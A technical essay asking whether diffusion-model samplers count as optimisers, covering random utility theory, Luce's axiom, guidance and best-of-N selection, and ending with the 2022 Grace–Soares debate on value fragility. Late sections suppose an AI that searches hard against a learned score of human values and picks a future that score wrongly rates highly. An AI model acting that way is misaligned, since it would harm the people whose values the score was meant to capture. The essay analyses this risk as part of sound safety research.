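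One way to construct such a process is to draw the overall maximum first and then draw its location from the target distribution. The remaining space is split in two, and the procedure is repeated in each part with lower maxima. The sample is therefore drawn before the rest of the utility function that it maximises. The process also gives values to only a countable list of random points, so it almost certainly gives no value to any particular photograph.

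A* sampling avoids having to sample from the target first. It splits the target's log-density into the log-density of a simpler distribution and a remainder, and draws the Gumbel process for the simpler distribution. It then searches for the point where the Gumbel value plus the remainder is largest. Upper bounds on the remainder let it discard whole regions, and it stops when the best total it has found exceeds every remaining bound. The algorithm produces an exact sample by actually comparing alternatives.

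A* sampling with one bound for the whole space needs as many candidates as ordinary rejection sampling, which proposes items at random and keeps each with a probability proportional to its density relative to the proposal's. *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) derives both methods from one framework. With one bound and uniform random proposals, either method would need at least $10^{4{,}680}$ candidates per sample for the pictures of Guth and colleagues. Better bounds would reduce the number, and Maddison and colleagues report that refined bounds let their method evaluate the density less often than a close rival. But a diffusion network supplies scores, not bounds, and its sampler does no such search and matches A* sampling only in the distribution of its outputs.

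### Where a diffusion model could get menus

Like the entropy objective, random utility can fit any choice probabilities on a single menu, because one can set $\alpha$ equal to the log-probabilities. The theory makes predictions only about how choices change when the menu changes.

Yang and Brandenburger show how much each version of the theory predicts. They start with rules that pick one item from every menu and keep the same pick in any smaller menu that still contains it. A probabilistic mixture of such rules is in effect a random-utility model. They prove that these mixtures are exactly the choice rules that satisfy a no-Dutch-book condition, which in betting terms means that nobody can combine bets into a sure loss. Mixtures that also obey Luce's axiom form a narrower class. If the weights in the mixture may be negative, the theory predicts nothing, because every choice rule on a finite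 set fits it.

If a program creates the menus by discarding unwanted outputs, as in the two-image case described earlier, Luce's axiom follows from arithmetic for any sampler. The individual choices also look consistent. If the sampler's sequence of images is fixed in advance and images are ranked by how early they first appear in it, the program always returns the highest-ranked image on the menu. This ranking is a valid random utility function, although it reflects only the order in which the images appear.

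Inpainting gives a better test. A person fixes some of the pixels and the model fills in the rest, so the menu is every image that agrees with the fixed pixels. Two such menus either have nothing in common or overlap in a third menu of the same kind, as Yang and Brandenburger's theorem requires. Dai and Du point out that one energy function over all the variables also defines the conditional distribution for any fixed subset of them, and only the normalising constant changes. Exact inpainting therefore keeps the odds between any two complete images the same across menus. A practical sampler has to compute the filled-in pixels some other way and can fail the test.

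A prompt usually changes the utility of each image rather than the menu of available images. Suppose that two dog photographs are equally common, but people caption the first "a dog" half of the time and the second only a tenth of the time, because they tend to mention its background. The prompt "a dog" makes the first photograph five times as likely as the second but removes neither. It adds $\log p(c \mid x)$, the log-probability of the prompt $c$ given the image $x$, to the stable part of the utility, much as rain lowers the utility of cycling. A condition acts as a menu only if every image either certainly meets it or certainly fails it.

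### Approximate samplers change the odds

A common shortcut for inpainting uses an unconditional model and, at every step, overwrites the known pixels with a freshly noised copy of their true values. Take two pixels whose values are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, and fix the first at $a$. The second should then have mean $\rho a$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. If the noising process adds noise without rescaling and the steps are very small, the reverse SDE with this shortcut instead gives

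$$\text{mean} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\, a, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{2\rho} \ln \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.8$ and $a = 2$, the correct mean and standard deviation are 1.6 and 0.6, but the shortcut gives 1.0 and 0.70. The pull towards agreement is too weak because the score for the second pixel depends on the noisy copy of the first, even though the first pixel's true value is known exactly.

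The shortcut reverses the odds between two images. Under the full model, the image with pixel values (2, 1.6) is 1.65 times as probable as (2, 1.0). With the first pixel fixed at 2, the shortcut makes (2, 1.0) about 1.4 times as probable as (2, 1.6), so Luce's axiom fails even though the network's score is exact.

Random utility can still hold when Luce's axiom fails, because a mixture of consistent rules need not keep the odds between two items constant across menus. But random utility, like the entropy objective, predicts that removing items never makes a remaining item less likely to be chosen. An item that ranks highest on a large menu under a given taste also ranks highest on any smaller menu that contains it.

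Strong classifier-free guidance violates even this rule. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the interval from 1 to 2, the other is spread evenly from −2 to −1, and both are equally common. The label for the positive class is a true menu, since it removes only the negative items. Without a label, a quarter of the outputs lie between 1 and 1.5. Exact conditioning would raise that share to a half. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that guidance with a large enough weight puts nearly all outputs close to 2, so the share between 1 and 1.5 falls below a quarter.

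No random-utility model with fixed utilities and a fixed distribution of tastes can describe the sampler across these two menus. We could let the label change the utilities too, but a model with utilities fitted separately to each menu can match any behaviour.

### Red buses and blue buses

Gerard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom in 1960 that economists now usually explain with an example about buses. A traveller takes the car half of the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay the same, so if the traveller is equally likely to take either bus, all three options must have a probability of one third. But a traveller who doesn't care about colour should still take the car half of the time and split the other half between the buses.

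*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) gives a formula that shows where the axiom fails. Under Luce's model, a new option takes the same fraction of every existing option's probability, and that fraction equals the new option's own probability. The blue bus therefore takes a third of the car's probability and a third of the red bus's, when it should take only from the red bus.

The same problem arises in training data. Suppose a dataset has one photograph of a car and one of a bus, and someone adds a near-copy of the bus. A model that matches the data now produces the car a third of the time instead of half. The log-probability of the car photograph has fallen by 0.41, although nothing about it has changed. In general, for a kind of image with $n$ members,

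$$\log P(\text{kind}) = \log n + \log(\text{average probability of a member}).$$

A kind of image with 1,000 equally probable near-copies has a log-probability 6.9 higher than that of a single copy, although none of the images is better. In the Gumbel construction, the kind is sampled more often because each copy gets its own noise draw, and the highest of 1,000 totals of utility plus noise tends to be 6.9 higher than a single total.

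Copies sometimes carry information about quality, because people repost pictures they like. A picture with a thousand copies may be better liked than one with two. But a web crawler that visits the same page twice also produces copies, and the log-probability is the same in both cases. Where it does reflect preferences, they are those of the people who posted the pictures.

Another reply is that near-identical images should share a random term, just as a traveller's feelings about buses apply to both colours. If the car and the two buses each have probability one third and every option has independent noise, all three utilities are equal. If the two buses share one Gumbel draw and a coin toss decides between them, the utility of a bus has to be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than that of the car. Both models fit the same sampler exactly. To tell them apart, one would have to remove the blue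 bus and see whether the car's share rises to a half or stays at a third. Exact conditioning raises it to a half, as the independent-noise model predicts, but it would do so for any distribution with these probabilities.

### The starting noise as a random taste

The Gumbel draws are a mathematical device that no diffusion sampler carries out. The probability-flow ODE has one random input, the starting noise $z$. If $z$ represents the taste that varies from one choice to the next, perhaps each run returns the image with the highest utility under that taste.

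On a single menu this always works. Let $U_z(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is the image that $z$ leads to and 0 otherwise. A more informative utility exists in one dimension, where paths of the ODE cannot cross, so the lowest starting values go to the lowest outcomes. Put the outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at −1, 0 and +1. With standard normal noise, the ODE returns −1 when $z$ is below 0, +1 when $z$ is above 0.84, and 0 in between. Each $z$ then gets the outcome that maximises

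$$z\,x - a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ works like a price, equal to 0 for the first two outcomes and 0.84 for the third. A high $z$ is a taste for high values, and the price keeps the third outcome from becoming too popular.

The reading fails when the menu changes. If the third outcome is removed, the remaining two have probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, and the exact ODE's boundary between −1 and 0 moves from $z = 0$ to $z = 0.32$. The starting noises in that range, 12.5 per cent of the total, led to 0 when all three outcomes were available but now lead to −1. A traveller with such preferences would choose the bus over the car when a bicycle was also available, but the car when it was not. The formula $zx - a(x)$ can represent this change only if $a(0)$ rises to 0.32, which makes the utility depend on the menu.

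The overall proportions still obey Luce's axiom, so a random-utility model with Gumbel noise fits them on both menus. But the model's random tastes are not the ODE's starting noises. In more than one dimension, the ODE need not maximise any utility of the form $z \cdot x - a(x)$, even on one menu, because that would require the map from noise to image to be the gradient of a convex function.

The sampler also never compares two finished candidates and keeps the better one, as A* sampling and best-of-$N$ do. That would not by itself rule out a utility function, which only has to describe the pattern of choices, but in the case of the starting noise the pattern itself is inconsistent.

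## When it explains anything to call the sampler an optimiser

A utility function that gives 1 to whatever image the starting noise produces fits every run of a sampler on a single menu of options. A utility function can be constructed in the same way for a falling stone or a program that prints random digits. Calling a sampler an optimiser is therefore informative only if the description could have been wrong, or if it predicts something that a plain account of the sampler leaves out.

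### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave this triviality argument its best-known form in 2018. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the system does what it actually would in each situation, and 0 to every other history. The system maximises this function, even if it is a robot that only twitches. The theorems of expected utility allow such a function because they don't restrict what counts as an outcome, so a complete history can be one.

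One reply is to restrict what the utility can depend on. If it can depend only on the finished image, the claim that a sampler maximises it can be false. But the only such utilities that fit plain sampling are the flat ones discussed earlier, which do not predict how often each kind of image appears.

Another reply appeals to simplicity, since a function that lists every action looks like a long and clumsy explanation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity does not pick out the right reward. They describe behaviour $\pi$ as the result of a reward $R$ and a planner $P$, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so every pair that fits satisfies

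$$K(\pi) \le K(P, R) + c.$$

Conversely, any program for the behaviour gives a contrived planner-reward pair. The reward is 1 for doing what the program does, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. This pair has length at most $K(\pi) + c'$. The constants $c$ and $c'$ do not depend on the behaviour, so the contrived pair is always nearly as short as the shortest pair. Reversing the sign of the reward and using a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward gives another pair of about the same length.

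The same ambiguity affects a diffusion model. We can say that it values an image at $R(x) = \log p_0(x)$ and draws images with probability proportional to $e^{R(x)}$. We can also say that it values an image at $R'(x) = -\log p_0(x)$, which makes static its favourite, and draws images with probability proportional to $e^{-R'(x)}$, acting against its own preferences. Both descriptions fit every output. Most people would dismiss the second, but only because they assume that a system acts to satisfy its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

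A stricter notion of optimisation concerns what a system does in unfamiliar circumstances. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. One of her examples is a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of reflexes, "equivalent to a kind of vector field of motions". We have no reason to expect such a robot to find new ways of tidying when its usual ones fail.

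A score network is a vector field, and some evidence suggests that it resembles this robot. When Pfrommer and colleagues started image models from wider noise than they had been trained on, the images had severe artefacts. A system that sought realistic images might have compensated, although a weak optimiser could also have failed. Grace mentions the image generator DALL-E, whose 2022 version was a diffusion model, as a system that transforms inputs without "trying" to bring about an outcome.

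### Inverse reinforcement learning on a sampler

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward $R$ from behaviour. The common maximum-entropy form assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{R}$. Applied to the finished images of a plain sampler, it would return $\log p_0$ plus a constant, which only restates the model's distribution.

Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use ideas from this field to automate the choice of sampler settings, which engineers usually tune by trial and error. They do not infer a reward. The denoiser stays fixed, and a second network, the policy, takes the current noisy item and its noise level as input and outputs a setting for the next step. Depending on the experiment, the setting is the guidance weight, the amount of fresh noise, or whether to return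 to a higher noise level.

Inverse reinforcement learning normally learns from an expert's behaviour. Here, noised training images take the expert's place. Let $\mu_E$ describe how often the noised data occupy each combination of item and noise level, and let $\mu_\theta$ describe how often the sampler visits it. Training minimises a divergence between the two, defined by a convex function $f$. Bourdrez and colleagues prove that the training signal at each visited state is

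$$h_f(\rho) = f(\rho) - \rho f'(\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_\theta},$$

and that training favours settings that lead to low values of it. For $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E, \mu_\theta)$, the function is $f(\rho) = \rho \log \rho$ and the signal is $-\rho$. For the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\theta, \mu_E)$, it is $1 - \log \rho$. In both cases the policy learns to reach states where $\rho$ is high, so $\rho$ is the nearest thing to a reward in the method.

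However, $\rho$ differs from a fixed utility function because the value it assigns to a state depends on how often the sampler already visits that state. A state that the sampler visits too rarely has a ratio above 1, and the ratio falls as visits become more common. If the sampler matched the noised data exactly, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and no state would be better than any other.

The designers choose the divergence and how much weight each noise level gets. With learned guidance on CIFAR-10, the first divergence gave a precision (how realistic the outputs are) of 79.8 and a recall (how much of the data's variety they cover) of 71.9, while the reversed one gave 81.2 and 70.6. The denoiser and the data were the same, so the shift from variety towards realism came from the choice of divergence.

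As a tuning method, the policy performs about as well as careful hand-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its Fréchet inception distance was 2.02 or 2.38, depending on the divergence, compared with 2.07 for the best constant guidance weight. On ImageNet, learning the policy took about a ninth as much computation as a fine search over three settings, but more than twice as much as a coarse search over two.

Unlike a plain sampler, this policy selects from several options at every step. Some evidence suggests it still does not act like a maximiser of a fixed reward, which gains nothing by randomising if its input includes everything relevant. When Bourdrez and colleagues made a trained policy more deterministic, image quality on CIFAR-10 fell. This result is hard to interpret because they had trained the policy to randomise and its input does not include the number of steps remaining.

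### Does the sampler search?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined optimisers by their internal workings. Under their definition, an optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything.

A plain sampler updates a single item and never compares it with alternatives. Its network outputs a direction in which to change the item, not a rating of it. An energy network does compute an explicit scalar. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as optimisation, so a sampler that follows the gradient of a fixed energy without noise would probably qualify, but the standard samplers do not do this.

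Best-of-$N$ clearly counts as an optimiser, though the optimiser is the whole program, and the diffusion network only proposes candidates. Classifier guidance is a borderline case, because the classifier's gradient gives a direction at each step that raises the probability of the target class, but the model's own score may move the sample in a different direction.

The definition also covers a search hidden inside the network. Some researchers think that a network with a fixed number of layers can hardly implement a powerful search, while others say that nobody knows what architecture a search needs. A diffusion sampler runs its network many times and feeds each result back in, which allows more computation for a search than a single pass would. But the network is trained to predict an average of clean images, which it can learn to do without ranking any images, so the training objective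 is no particular reason to expect a search.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

A related distinction comes from Bayesian statistics. Direct optimisation spends computation on the case at hand and looks for the best answer to it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, u(a, s),$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a$ a possible answer. Amortised optimisation spends its computation in advance. It fits a function to many examples of situations and answers, and then applies that function to each new situation. A chess program that looks ahead many moves is a direct optimiser, while a network that has learned to imitate strong players' moves is an amortised one.

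A practical test of the distinction is to increase the computation per output and see what the outputs approach. A direct optimiser gets closer to the maximum. When a plain diffusion sampler takes finer steps, its outputs get closer to the data distribution, even if this moves them away from the mode, as in the earlier example with standard normal data. With best-of-$N$, by contrast, the winner's average reward keeps rising as $N$ grows. It was 1.77 for 16 candidates in the earlier example, and it is 3.24 for 1,000.

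Critics of the distinction object that many systems are hybrids, in which a trained network proposes options and a search chooses among them, as in best-of-$N$. They also deny that amortised systems are inherently safer, since almost any task can be phrased as modelling a distribution. For example, a diffusion model trained on the plans of a skilled and ruthless planner would be amortised but would still produce skilled and ruthless plans.

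Distinguishing direct from amortised optimisation helps predict how a system responds to a change of goal. Under the conditions described earlier, a particle method, which is direct, and fine-tuning, which is amortised, produce the same tilted distribution. But if the user reverses the reward, the particle method samples according to the new reward at once, while the fine-tuned model keeps sampling according to the old one until someone retrains it.

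### How much a goal predicts

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024 that ignores the mechanism and asks how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a single choice among $n$ options, let $q(x)$ be the actual probability of option $x$ and $u$ a proposed utility. The measure is

$$\max_\beta \sum_x q(x) \left[ \log \frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{\sum_y e^{\beta u(y)}} - \log \frac{1}{n} \right],$$

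where $\beta$ here sets how strictly the chooser follows $u$. The bracket compares two predictions of the same choice, one from a noisy pursuer of $u$ and one from a chooser who picks at random.

A die that shows six half of the time and each other face a tenth of the time scores 0.18 nats for the goal of high numbers. It scores 0.29 for the goal of sixes alone, which is the most that any utility can achieve for this die. A die that always showed six would score 1.79. The loaded die therefore scores low for a goal proposed in advance, but if we choose $u$ after seeing the frequencies, we can always reach the maximum for the observed behaviour.

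The comparison with random choice is a problem for images. With $u = \log p_0$, a correct sampler's score is $\log n$ minus the entropy of its outputs. That score is about 10,800 nats for small greyscale photographs, by the estimates of Guth and colleagues. Someone drawing photographs blindly from a large enough box would get the same score, because almost anything predicts photographs better than random pixels do.

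A more useful baseline is the base model $b$. For a reward $r$, the gain in prediction is then

$$\max_\beta \left\{ \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \log \mathbb{E}_b\!\left[e^{\beta r(x)}\right] \right\}.$$

For plain sampling, $q = b$, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm is at least as large as the first term for every $\beta$, and the gain is zero for every reward. Once we know the base distribution, attributing a goal to a plain sampler does not improve our predictions of its outputs.

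For an exact tilted distribution, the reward accounts for the whole divergence from the base. For best-of-16 with normally distributed rewards, the reward accounts for 1.56 of the 1.84 nats of divergence, or 85 per cent. The remainder arises because best-of-$N$ follows percentile rank instead of the reward itself.

Strong guidance can score much worse. Suppose two equally common classes do not overlap, each is spread evenly over an interval, and guidance puts all the outputs in the outer hundredth of one class. The divergence from the unconditional model is $\log 200 \approx 5.3$ nats. The probability of the class explains only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ of this, or 13 per cent, because it explains why the outputs belong to the class but not why they gather at its edge.

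The table compares the procedures under all three tests.

| Procedure | Search scored by an explicit objective? | What more computation approaches | What the goal predicts beyond the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | No | The data distribution | Nothing |
| Classifier-free guidance | No | The exact output of the guided equation | Class membership, but often not the position within the class |
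| Best of $N$ | Yes, in the selection loop | Ever higher reward | Most of the change |
| Particle method | Yes, across the population | The tilted distribution | All of the change, with enough particles |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | No, after training | The fine-tuned distribution | Nearly all of the change, if training succeeds |

Plain sampling is not optimisation under any of the tests, and their results differ most for fine-tuning. We can use the reward to predict what a fine-tuned model produces, even though the model no longer computes the reward. Calling that model an optimiser helps predict its outputs while conditions stay the same, but is misleading about what would happen if someone changed the reward.

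### The argument about generated faces

This question came up in a public dispute in 2022 about the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the result. For instance, a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile by this standard too, because a face without a nose does not look human, yet programs that learn from photographs generate faces with noses. She showed eight generated faces, without selecting the best, and all looked normal.

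Grace argued that a system that learns from many examples tends to make small errors, whereas a child who draws a face from memory may omit the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory may omit boredom. She also argued that Yudkowsky's examples do not show that small errors are disastrous. She thought it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as these programs learn faces would carry them out better than she does.

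Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, was not persuaded and replied that the example would matter to him once the supposedly most face-like image looked human.

The best argument for his reply is that selection makes rare errors more common. Suppose that most faces get a learned score near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, but that one candidate in a million is not a face and scores 20. A generator that draws a single candidate returns a non-face once in a million images. Choosing the best of 16 raises the rate to 16 in a million. A search through ten million candidates returns a non-face more than 99.99 per cent of the time, although neither the generator nor the score has changed. An AI that used a learned score of human values to search for the best possible future might likewise choose one that the score wrongly rates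 highly.

Several commenters objected that Soares had misunderstood image generators. Diffusion models sample from a distribution of images and do not maximise face-likeness, so using more computation for sampling does not produce a monstrous, exaggerated face. One commenter added that setting a generator's random input to zero, its most probable value, gives an ordinary face.

The way plain diffusion models sample supports the objection. The faces Grace showed came from a generative adversarial network, which is a different kind of generator but also turns random noise into an image without searching for the highest score. The claim about zero input is weaker, because the most probable input need not produce the most probable image, let alone the most face-like one. In Pfrommer and colleagues' tests on diffusion models, zero input sometimes produced flat or striped pictures.

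The objection also stops being true once someone adds steering. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that very strong guidance can push nearly all outputs outside the data. One commenter who defended diffusion models conceded that diffusion planners behave similarly, since stronger steering yields higher-scoring but less realistic plans.

Soares's defenders answered that the difference between sampling and maximising was his point. A score that guides a search has to be accurate everywhere the search might go, which is much harder to achieve than a model of typical faces that only has to be accurate where faces are common. The defenders argued that if AI systems are to achieve better results than the people they learn from, something has to push them beyond typical examples.

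The other side answered that a planner can combine a score with a model of realistic plans to search for plans that are both good and plausible, and that its designers can keep training the score as the planner improves. On this view, a likely failure is an unrealistic plan that does not work, and the real danger is a score that fails to separate good plans from bad ones. The defenders replied that the model of realistic plans helps only near its training data. One of them made the directly testable prediction that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, however carefully a classifier steered it.

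The defenders also pointed out that people can judge almost any face at a glance but can mistake a harmful plan for a good one. They added that one bad face in a million does no harm, but a powerful system might cause harm with a single bad decision.

Normal-looking faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated distribution, but they are no evidence on the disputed question of whether a learned score would survive a determined search, because plain sampling doesn't involve one. Where researchers did push towards an extreme, the results gave neither side clear support. Images with unusually high density looked like cartoons or blurs, but density doesn't measure how much an image resembles a face. Images pushed towards a learned reward often became worse by other standards, although adding a KL penalty with a well-chosen weight can still improve quality.

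None of this shows whether future AI systems will work more like samplers or more like searches, or how accurately a system must learn human values for the result to remain acceptable. Nor does it show whether a system that had learned those values accurately would act on them, since a network can model a preference without pursuing it.
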